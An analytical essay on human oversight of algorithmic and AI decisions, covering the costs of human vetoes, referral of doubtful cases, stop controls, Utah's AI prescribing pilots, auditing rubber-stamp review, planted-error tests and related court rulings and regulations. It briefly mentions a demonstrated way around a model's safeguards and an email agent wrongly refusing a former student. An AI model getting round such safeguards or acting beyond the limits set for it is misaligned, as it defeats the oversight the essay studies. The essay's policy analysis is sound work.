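In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight they require, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supervise it, and then blame that person when the algorithm causes harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency's staff wrongly accuse 100 out of 1,000 benefit claimants of fraud. A new algorithm would wrongly accuse 300, so nobody would approve it for use alone. The agency adds a reviewer who catches 60% of the algorithm's errors and makes no new ones. The reviewer has done well by the standards of the experiments, but 120 people are still wrongly accused, 20 more than before. A report that the reviewer stopped 180 errors would be true, but it would make the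 algorithm look safer than the process it replaced.

Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This is more demanding than adding a reviewer, and it could delay both useful and harmful systems.

One reply is that Green's first premise is too general. Some reviewers do catch most errors, as the knee clinicians did, and their results depended on their skill and on what they could see. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* accordingly proposes four conditions for an effective overseer:

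1. The person has enough power over the system and its effects to change the outcome.
2. The person has access to the relevant facts about the system and the situation.
3. The person has enough self-control to act on their judgement, which fatigue or stress can prevent.
4. The person's intentions fit the role.

The Ethiopian Airlines pilots did not meet the first condition once the air pressure on the tail was too great for them to turn the wheel. The dermatology physicians seem to have struggled with the second, since they often couldn't tell whether a source supported the answer. A reviewer who will lose a bonus for overruling the software may not meet the fourth condition.

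These conditions only partly address Green's argument. They describe what a good overseer needs, but a person can meet all four and still have a low catch rate, because the errors are rare or the person is less skilled than the machine. An agency could also claim to meet them with nothing more than a training certificate. They are more useful as a checklist before measuring the catch rate than as a substitute for measuring it.

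Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of a veto. A claimant may have a right to explain their case to a person, even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm. Green's objection is weaker against a rule that openly serves this purpose, as long as the agency doesn't also present the hearing as proof that its algorithm is safe.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who should have to produce evidence, and when. Green would require an agency to show that its reviewers can oversee an algorithm before the agency uses it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and Article 26 requires that those people be competent, but neither requires anyone to measure how many errors they stop.

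## What review costs, and which decisions to send to a person

An agency needs to know more than its reviewers' catch rate to decide whether to employ them. Reviewers cost money, delay decisions and overrule some correct ones, and a missed error may do far more harm than a needless correction. The agency can weigh all of these factors in one calculation, which also helps to identify the cases that most need a person.

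### When a veto reduces the expected loss

Suppose a machine errs in a share *p* of cases, and each uncaught error causes a loss of *L*. Without a reviewer, the average loss per case is *p* × *L*.

A reviewer with catch rate *d* lets through only a share 1 − *d* of the errors. The reviewer also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct outputs, at a cost of *M* each, and every review costs *k* in staff time and delay. The average loss per case is then

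*p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *k*.

This is smaller than *p* × *L* when

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *k*.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm the reviewer causes plus the cost of the review.

The table applies this to two machines. All the numbers are illustrative. An uncaught error costs $100,000, a wrongful veto costs $20,000, a review costs $50, and the reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs.

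| Average per case | Weaker machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Harm prevented | $3,000 | $60 |
| Harm from wrongful vetoes | $380 | about $399 |
| Review and delay | $50 | $50 |
| **Effect of the veto** | **saves $2,570** | **loses about $389** |

Reviewers catch a smaller share of the better machine's errors because people tend to miss rare errors. Most of the loss comes from wrongful vetoes, so even free reviewers would do more harm than good. A reviewer who never wrongly overruled the machine would be barely worth the money, preventing $60 of harm for $50.

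The calculation assumes that every error costs the same, that the reviewer acts before the harm occurs, and that catching an error leads to the right outcome. It also assumes that a $10 million loss is exactly 100 times as bad as a $100,000 one, and that having a reviewer doesn't make anyone earlier in the decision chain less careful. Real catch rates are uncertain because most estimates come from experiments.

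If an insurer's software wrongly refuses a scan, the patient bears most of the harm, while the insurer pays for the reviewers and any needless scans they approve. Suppose the insurer bears only a tenth of the harm. With the weaker machine, review then saves the insurer $300 a case but costs it $430, so the insurer would rather drop review, even though review saves $2,570 a case overall. This is a good reason for a law to require review instead of leaving the choice to the insurer.

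### Twenty seconds or half an hour

An organisation that receives 1,000 recommendations a day needs less than six hours of reviewers' time if each review takes 20 seconds, so one person could do all of them. If each review takes 30 minutes, it would need 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight hours each without a break. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 20-second review costs 56 cents and a half-hour review costs the $50 in the table.

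The longer review can still be worth its extra cost. Suppose that a 20-second review catches 10% of the weaker machine's errors and a half-hour review catches 60%, with the same wrongful veto rate. The longer review then prevents another $2,500 of harm per case for about $49 of extra time. With the better machine, raising the catch rate from 10% to 30% prevents only $40 more harm per case, which is less than the extra time costs. A manager who sees the payroll but not the missed errors will probably choose the short review with either machine.

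Some organisations could not realistically afford enough staff for the longer review. One American army corps hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and spending half an hour reviewing each would keep 500 people busy at once.

Review also creates queues. If reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day and 1,200 arrive, the backlog after five days is a full day's work. As it grows, more cases get the default outcome because no reviewer has responded in time. For a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets, the delay may do more harm than the error that review would have caught.

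### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

An average error rate of 5% can hide large differences between cases. Suppose the weaker machine flags 200 of its 1,000 daily recommendations as doubtful, and 48 of those are wrong, compared with only 2 of the other 800. With the same costs and catch rate as before, reviewing a flagged case saves about $14,000 on average, while reviewing one of the others loses about $300. If people review only the flagged cases, the work falls from 500 hours to 100 and the total loss falls as well.

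In general, review pays only for cases in which the chance of an error exceeds

(*f* × *M* + *k*) ÷ (*d* × *L* + *f* × *M*),

which is about 0.75% with these figures.

Researchers in Sweden tested a form of referral in MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

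The ASCO Post reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, without more false positives. If workload means the number of readings, each scan was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice, so roughly one scan in eight went to a second radiologist.

Screening detects some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to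 accept up to 20% more, so AI-supported screening met their standard. It also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

These are strong results, and they support using AI to decide how much human attention a case receives. But every scan still had at least one human reader, so the results don't show that software could safely handle the low-risk scans alone.

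Referral is least reliable when the software is confident and wrong, because those cases get the least attention. The ten readers in the mammography experiment found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark than they found without AI. A hospital can partly guard against this by sending a random selection of low-risk scans to a second radiologist who doesn't know the score. Some laws also limit referral. California's requires a clinician to review every medical refusal, however confident the software is.

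### Limits set in advance

An AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour, and a person who had to approve each one would be doing much of the agent's work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the person do most of the overseeing before the agent starts, by writing down its rules, constraints and values, and when it must hand a matter over to a person. Afterwards, the person would inspect the logs and revise the instructions.

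Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The researcher might let it schedule meetings and decline routine invitations, forbid it to share unpublished results, and have it pass every message from a journalist to them. At the end of the week, the researcher might discover that it had turned away a former student who needed a reference, and then change the rules.

The proposal builds on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain because people's attention drifts, so Baum and colleagues propose shifting effort from monitoring to planning and learning.

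They also point out that a human assistant learns an employer's broader aims through training and conversation. An agent may not, so the employer has to state those aims. Fifty polite refusals could damage the research group's reputation even if each one is reasonable, and no rule about individual emails would prevent that.

This method can fail if the person chooses the wrong limits, if the agent misreads or ignores them, or if the inspection misses the problem. It helps to enforce the most important limits outside the agent. If a company tells its purchasing agent to spend no more than $500, the agent may misunderstand, but a bank card with a $500 limit will still decline any larger payment. Nobody can set a limit for a danger they haven't thought of, so the company also needs a way to stop the agent.

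### Stop controls

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop button is of little use unless someone has decided who may press it, what they may stop, what evidence they need and whose knowledge counts.

Even when anyone is allowed to stop a machine, people may not do it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, with his shirt tightening around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Stopping an escalator without good reason is also dangerous, because a sudden stop can injure riders.

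Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. The obstacle was mostly a lack of legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly a lack of technical means for physical harms and AI agents. People probably stop AI systems more often than the 80% figure suggests, because a system stopped early enough may never cause a recorded incident.

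Only seven of the 40 legal and policy documents on AI that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may resume.

Stopping an AI system can also affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. An organisation that may need to stop a system for only one function, region or group of users has to build that ability beforehand.

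An organisation also has to plan for what happens after it switches an AI system off. If a health service switches off its prescribing software on a Friday evening, some patients may run out of medicine before a clinic opens on Monday. Staff who know this will hesitate to switch it off unless a pharmacist or doctor is ready to take over.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Organisations can also release a system in stages and reduce human review as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with software that prescribes acne treatment. Nolla Health runs the one-year pilot under an agreement that relaxes some of the state's rules, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

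To use the app, adults in Utah verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and photograph their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

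| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a physician |

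Stage 1 requires approval beforehand, and later stages move to review after the event. In stage 2 a patient may already be using the cream when the physician decides it was the wrong one. Stage 1 must last at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Patients can message a physician at any time.

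ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same three stages but mentions one physician in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. It also reports the company's statement that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that Utah is not endorsing the product and forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, such as whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

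Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes will be mild and patients can stop using a cream. Staged release would be harder to justify for a drug whose first wrong dose could kill.

### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose stage 1 ends without a single serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

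or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, 100 clean cases therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. If the company went on to treat 10,000 people, 3% would mean 300 serious errors. More generally, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is about 3 divided by the number of cases. After 500 clean cases it is about 0.6%, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

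In the earlier example, review costs more than it saves when the machine errs in fewer than about 0.75% of cases. An organisation with those costs would need to see about 400 cases with no errors to be reasonably confident that its machine's error rate was that low. Utah can accept more uncertainty because the wrong acne cream rarely causes $100,000 of harm.

Even the 3% holds only if the cases are independent and resemble later ones. If nearly all of the first 100 patients have light skin, the result will be weak evidence of how the software reads photographs of dark skin. A side effect that appears after ten weeks of use may not show up in a four-week stage.

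The agreement target has a similar weakness. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. Agreement may also overstate accuracy, because physicians see the software's choice before they approve it and may be swayed by it. Utah could test this by having physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the software's.

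The state's earlier pilot shows how hard it is to interpret disagreements. In the pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards.

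A physician who rejects one of the system's renewals may be stopping a dangerous one or refusing a safe one. The number of disagreements therefore can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a wrongful veto rate unless someone separately judges who was right. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors.

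The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports no known serious safety incidents after about three months, at which point a clinician still had to authorise every renewal. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

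Sampling takes less physician time than full review, but it protects patients less directly. If Nolla's app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month in stage 3, a physician would check 100 of them. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the sample would contain at least one error in about 63% of months. If a fault affected only five of the 1,000 patients, the sample would miss all five in about 59% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch errors that the sample misses, if patients report them.

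### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

The better machine in the first table illustrates a common argument that human vetoes do more harm than good once the machine is accurate enough.

Recent results in diagnosis make the argument more pressing. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in diagnosing patients and managing their care. Some of the cases came from a real emergency department.

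In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced another study in *Science*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, works like a panel of doctors, with several AI agents that propose diagnoses, question one another, order tests and weigh the cost of each test. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these results:

| | AI | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
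|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

In a separate set of emergency cases, the AI was right in 80% and physicians in 47%.

The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun research with real patients at a Boston hospital.

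A more important limit for vetoes is that the study compared the AI with physicians working separately. No physician saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to reject it, so the study measured neither a catch rate nor a wrongful veto rate. It does show that a good reviewer would override the AI selectively, because physicians who replaced its diagnosis with their own every time would have cut accuracy on the difficult cases from 83% to 36%.

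If an AI is wrong in 17 of 100 cases, a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors prevents about 5. Review still reduces total errors if the reviewer wrongly overrules fewer than about 6% of the correct diagnoses. At the rates found in the dermatology study, reviewers would prevent about 6 errors in 100 cases but add 9. At the rates found in the knee study, they would prevent about 11 and add fewer than 1. Those rates may not apply to difficult diagnoses, but they show that whether review reduces errors depends on the reviewer as well as on the AI's accuracy.

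A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still have important information that the machine lacks. For example, a family doctor may know that a patient never takes the tablets listed in the record. It would make sense to let that doctor overrule the diagnosis for a stated reason of this kind, and to have a second physician review any override based only on a general impression. This should lower the rate of wrongful vetoes while still letting the doctor correct the errors they are well placed to catch.

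The argument against human vetoes is strongest when the machine rarely errs, the reviewer has no extra information, and every mistake is fairly small. More decisions will meet these conditions as machines improve.

### Reasons to keep a human last word

Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a veto. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also "about judgment, context, and accountability". He was objecting to clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight, after Utah announced its pilot for renewing prescriptions.

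Accountability doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. This is reasonable for a bank that screens millions of card payments, because a senior manager who answers for the whole system can set its limits, order audits and switch it off, which a clerk who approves thousands of alerts can't do. But a customer whose card the system has blocked still needs to reach someone who can unblock it.

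Baum and colleagues defend a similar position for AI agents. In their view, someone who sets an agent's limits must answer morally for what it does, even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This means they must explain and justify the arrangement to the people it affects. But if they could not have foreseen how the agent would behave, they may be able to offer only an explanation.

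Legitimacy is a stronger reason for a veto in individual cases. A defendant may be owed a hearing before a judge even if software would make fewer mistakes. The cost formula can include this as a dollar value for having a person decide. With the better machine in the first table, that value would have to exceed about $389 per case to justify review. Many people would probably think a human decision was worth that much before someone goes to prison, but not before a shop refuses a refund.

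A veto may also prevent disasters too rare to show up in average error rates. Suppose that one output in a million would cause $10 billion of harm, and that the other costs are unchanged. A reviewer who catches 30% of such errors prevents an average of $3,000 of harm per case, compared with a review cost of about $450. Nobody could rule out a risk that small by testing, since it would take about three million cases without such an error. But a reviewer who has approved hundreds of thousands of harmless outputs is unlikely to catch 30% of the catastrophic ones. If the real figure is 1%, review prevents only $100 of harm per case, which is less than it costs.

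The risk of disaster is therefore a better reason to require approval for the few actions that could cause one than to review every decision. At a dam, for example, software might need an engineer's approval only to open the main gates. The engineer would see few requests, have a reason to take each one seriously, and know that refusing is usually safe. The same reasoning supports requiring a person to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

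A country can let software drive cars or renew prescriptions without a person approving each decision, as long as people can still change its limits and switch it off. That becomes harder as software takes on more tasks. If software decides who receives loans, benefit payments and police visits, and officials no longer know how to do that work, they may still have the legal power to switch it off but be unable to do so in practice.

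## How to tell a real veto from a rubber stamp

An insurance company doctor who signed all 1,000 refusals that software recommended last month may have read every file and found nothing wrong, or may have read none of them. The signatures look the same either way, so an auditor, regulator or court has to examine how the doctor worked, or test whether the doctor notices errors.

### What an auditor can examine

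The quickest check is the time each review took. A doctor who signs a refusal 20 seconds after opening a 60-page file has not read it. A long review proves much less, because the system may record only how long the file was open. An insurer could also lengthen review times by disabling the "refuse" button for the first four minutes. It is harder to fake review times that rise with the difficulty of the file. If 3-page files and 200-page files both take four minutes, the doctor is probably just waiting for the button to become active.

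Access records show which documents the doctor opened, and whether this was before or after the software's recommendation appeared. They can't show that the doctor read the documents, and if a system opens every document automatically, every review looks thorough. The doctor's written reasons are better evidence if they mention something in the patient's records that the software's summary left out. But a language model with access to the file can write such reasons too, so an auditor might pick a few cases the doctor decided that morning and ask the doctor to explain them in person.

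Almost every reviewer has formal authority to disagree with the AI. To see whether that authority is real, an auditor can follow some overrides through the system and check whether they took effect, how long that took and who else had to sign. The more steps an override takes, the more often a busy doctor will agree with the AI instead.

Workload is easy to calculate from the number of cases and the hours worked. But a company can make the workload look lighter by counting reviewers who spend most of the week on other work, or by quoting a yearly average that hides the busiest weeks.

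An auditor can also compare the pay, promotions and dismissals of reviewers who often overrule the software with those of reviewers who rarely do. The patients suing UnitedHealth won access to such documents. Managers can discourage overrides without writing anything down, so it helps to interview former staff, who have less to lose. But a reviewer who often disagrees may have been rated poorly for overruling many correct recommendations, so someone has to check whether the overrides were right before treating the rating as proof of retaliation.

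Most of these checks depend on logs. In *Human review*, its guidance for auditing AI systems, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and to record what reviewers considered when making their final decision. The second record matters because a log of overrides alone leaves out the approvals, and rubber-stamping does harm when reviewers approve decisions they should have rejected. Staff can also fill in a log at the end of the month, so an auditor should prefer records that the system writes at the time and that nobody at the company can edit.

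### Why the override rate misleads

The share of outputs that reviewers overrule is easy to count and report. Overrides prove that a reviewer can disagree with the system, but not that they do so in the right cases. This limit applies to the suggestion in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a training firm's article on automated decisions about workers, that a reviewer should depart from the system's proposal "often enough to prove the route is real".

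If the machine's error rate is *p*, the reviewer's catch rate is *d* and the wrongful veto rate is *f*, then the override rate is

*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The first term is the errors that the reviewer stops, and the second is the correct outputs that the reviewer overrules. Suppose the machine errs in 1% of cases, and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the errors and wrongly overrules 0.5% of the correct outputs. The override rate is

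0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4%. Someone who never opens a file and overrules 1.4% of cases at random has the same rate. Over 10,000 cases, 100 of which the machine gets wrong, the two compare as follows:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | about 140 | about 140 |
| Machine errors stopped | 90 | about 1 |
| Correct outputs overruled | about 50 | about 139 |
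| Wrong outcomes after review | about 60 | about 237 |

With no review at all there would be 100 wrong outcomes, so the random reviewer more than doubles the number of mistakes.

The override rate also depends on how accurate the machine is. If an update cuts the machine's error rate to 0.2%, the careful reviewer's override rate falls to about 0.7%, although the reviewer works as before. A regulator who saw the rate halve might suspect complacency. And if regulators expected a certain rate, managers could reach it by telling staff to overrule a few cases every week.

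A very low override rate can show that a veto is a rubber stamp if the software's error rate is known. Reviewers catch an error only by overruling the software, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If independent experts find errors in 5% of the software's recommendations and reviewers overrule only 0.1%, the reviewers catch at most 2% of the errors.

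Experts could also estimate the catch rate directly by rereading a random sample of the cases that reviewers approved. This is slow when errors are rare. The careful reviewer, for example, leaves about 10 errors among some 9,860 approvals, so experts who reread 1,000 approvals would expect to find about one error.

### Testing with planted errors

Planting errors is a quicker test. A tester attaches wrong recommendations to cases with known answers and counts how many the reviewer stops.

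Suppose the reviewer stops all of 14 planted errors. If the true catch rate were 80%, the chance of this would be

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044,

and it would be smaller still for any lower catch rate. The result therefore supports a catch rate above 80% at 95% confidence. Thirteen errors would not quite be enough, since the chance would then be 5.5%. To support a catch rate above 90%, the reviewer would have to stop all of 29.

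A tester who wants to allow for one miss needs 22 planted errors to support the 80% figure. The tester must set the number beforehand; otherwise a company could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

A reviewer who rejects everything will also stop all 14 errors, so the test needs correct recommendations as well. If the reviewer accepts 59 out of 59 correct recommendations, the result supports a wrongful veto rate below 5%.

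A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch errors like those. Anyone can spot a recommendation to refuse a scan to a patient whose leg is visibly broken, so mistakes the software has really made are better material, especially those an earlier reviewer missed. Each reviewer also needs to see several planted errors. If 14 doctors each see only one, a doctor who catches half of all errors has an even chance of passing.

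Planting errors makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up more often, so the test may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch without it. If the software errs once in 1,000 cases and the tester plants an error in every 200, reviewers meet six times as many errors. The same effect is a reason to keep planting them. Airports use a similar method, in which X-ray software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. At one planted error in every 200 cases, a doctor who reviews 50 cases a day would meet 14 in about 11 working weeks.

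A company can cheat on a test of its human reviewers by warning them in advance, choosing its best ones, or planting errors that are too easy to spot. An outside tester who picks the cases and dates makes all three harder.

In another version of the test, two groups of doctors get the same file, but the attached recommendation is "approve" for one group and "refuse" for the other. If most decisions follow the recommendation, the software is largely making them. This is a rough measure of what the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven call tracking. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) summarises tracking as the condition that a system under meaningful human control responds to the relevant human reasons. For a back scan, those reasons are in the patient's records.

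The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option but not as one of its expectations. In it, someone supplies deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. The ICO's wording is brief and somewhat unclear, but the exercise seems to test whether reviewers stick to a justified disagreement under pressure, which is a different skill from noticing an error.

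### Planting errors where a mistake could kill

If a doctor approves a refusal planted as a test and the letter goes out, a real patient loses a scan. A planted overdose in a hospital's prescribing system could be fatal. Testing also deceives staff to some extent and takes time they could have spent on patients.

Several safeguards reduce these problems. The planted case should concern a fictional patient, or a copy of a closed case that no longer affects anyone's care. A technical block should keep the order from reaching the pharmacy whatever the reviewer decides, and the system should reveal the test immediately after the decision. Managers should tell staff in advance that test cases will appear, without saying when, and should not discipline anyone for a single miss. If the hospital wants to publish the results as research, an ethics committee will normally have to review the plan first.

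The block that keeps planted errors from reaching patients can also fail. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 times, the reviewer misses 20% of planted errors, and the test uses copies of real patients' files. One planted error in 5,000 would then reach a patient. A hospital group that planted 2,000 errors a year would have one reach a patient about every two and a half years. That rate might be tolerable if the error delayed a routine scan, but not if it led to a wrong dose of chemotherapy.

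Planting errors in live military work is much harder to justify. An officer who approves a false target could send a missile to a real place. Crews who know that some warnings are tests may also hesitate when a real missile is coming. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a large Soviet attack appeared by mistake on the live displays of NORAD, the North American air-defence command. Officers needed several minutes to confirm from satellites and radar that no missiles were coming.

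Armed forces can use simulation instead, on equipment not connected to weapons. For example, the software might recommend a building as a target because an eight-year-old record lists it as a military store. A recent image would show a school, but officers would see it only if they asked for it. The examiner would count how many asked.

People in a simulation usually know that someone is watching, so they may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift. They also know that nobody will die, which may make them less careful. Examiners can make the exercise more realistic by using the normal quota, making most of the recommendations correct and running it over a full shift. Even then, a poor result is probably more informative than a good one, because officers who miss the school while an examiner is watching are unlikely to do better when they are tired and unobserved.

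### The Uber ruling

Few courts have had results from such tests, so judges have mostly relied on how a company organised its reviews. In the best-known example, from the Netherlands, Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary. They asked Uber for the data and reasoning behind the decisions. The GDPR guarantees some of that information for automated decisions, so it mattered whether humans had really made these.

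On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed the cases. It found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. It ruled that day on three cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. It granted most of the drivers' requests for information, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time").

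After this ruling, a company that relies on human review must be prepared to describe what its reviewers did. The ruling gives less guidance on how much review is enough, because it dealt with symbolic involvement, which is an easy case. A reviewer who reads half of each file and almost always agrees with the software would be much harder to judge.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers, as Hennis reported in August 2026. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers about the automated decisions. It says the violations have ended. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved in these decisions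 and that drivers can challenge them.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make a company deploying an AI system prove its review was real. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If the system ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the company looks at the output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

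In one hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review, but not if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Evidence of a real veto includes an independent review of substantial information other than the AI's output, by someone with enough time, authority and subject expertise to carry it out. An employer can also cite a decision that differed from the AI's output, but this has the same weakness as the override rate, because such a decision may be random or wrong.

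The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had offered two versions of the test in August. Under the first, a company could rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The second emphasised independent review, authority and subject knowledge, and the adopted list, as Staney describes it, is closer to that version. I think the first had a practical advantage, because an auditor can check a time-stamped judgement fairly easily but would find it difficult to establish that someone who had already seen the score analysed the file independently.

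The presumption determines whether the law covers a decision, not whether the decision was fair. A company that rebuts it no longer owes the applicant an explanation or a human review under this law. If a bank employee studies a loan file for half an hour before refusing the loan, the law may not cover the refusal, provided the bank can show that the score played only a trivial part. This encourages companies to produce convincing paperwork as well as to review cases carefully.

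If the law applies and the applicant asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review, so the second reviewer can't rely on a summary from the system that scored the applicant.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrower and that companies needed at least 12 months to prepare. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the phrase was undefined and the promise was not binding.

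The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to Staney, the rules have been adopted but are not yet final, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

California's new privacy regulations take effect on the same day but use a different test. They apply to important decisions that a business makes without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employer in both states could use the same records of a hiring manager's review for both tests. Neither test, as these accounts describe it, requires the employer to measure how many of the software's errors the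 manager catches.

### British guidance and a European standard

In Britain, the legal test is whether human involvement in a decision is "meaningful". The ICO expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications, training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. It also expects a written test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable error rate. The plan covers the AI system's accuracy and bias, so an organisation could follow it and still not know how often its reviewers catch errors. But the samples would show how often the system errs, which is half of what an auditor needs to interpret an override rate.

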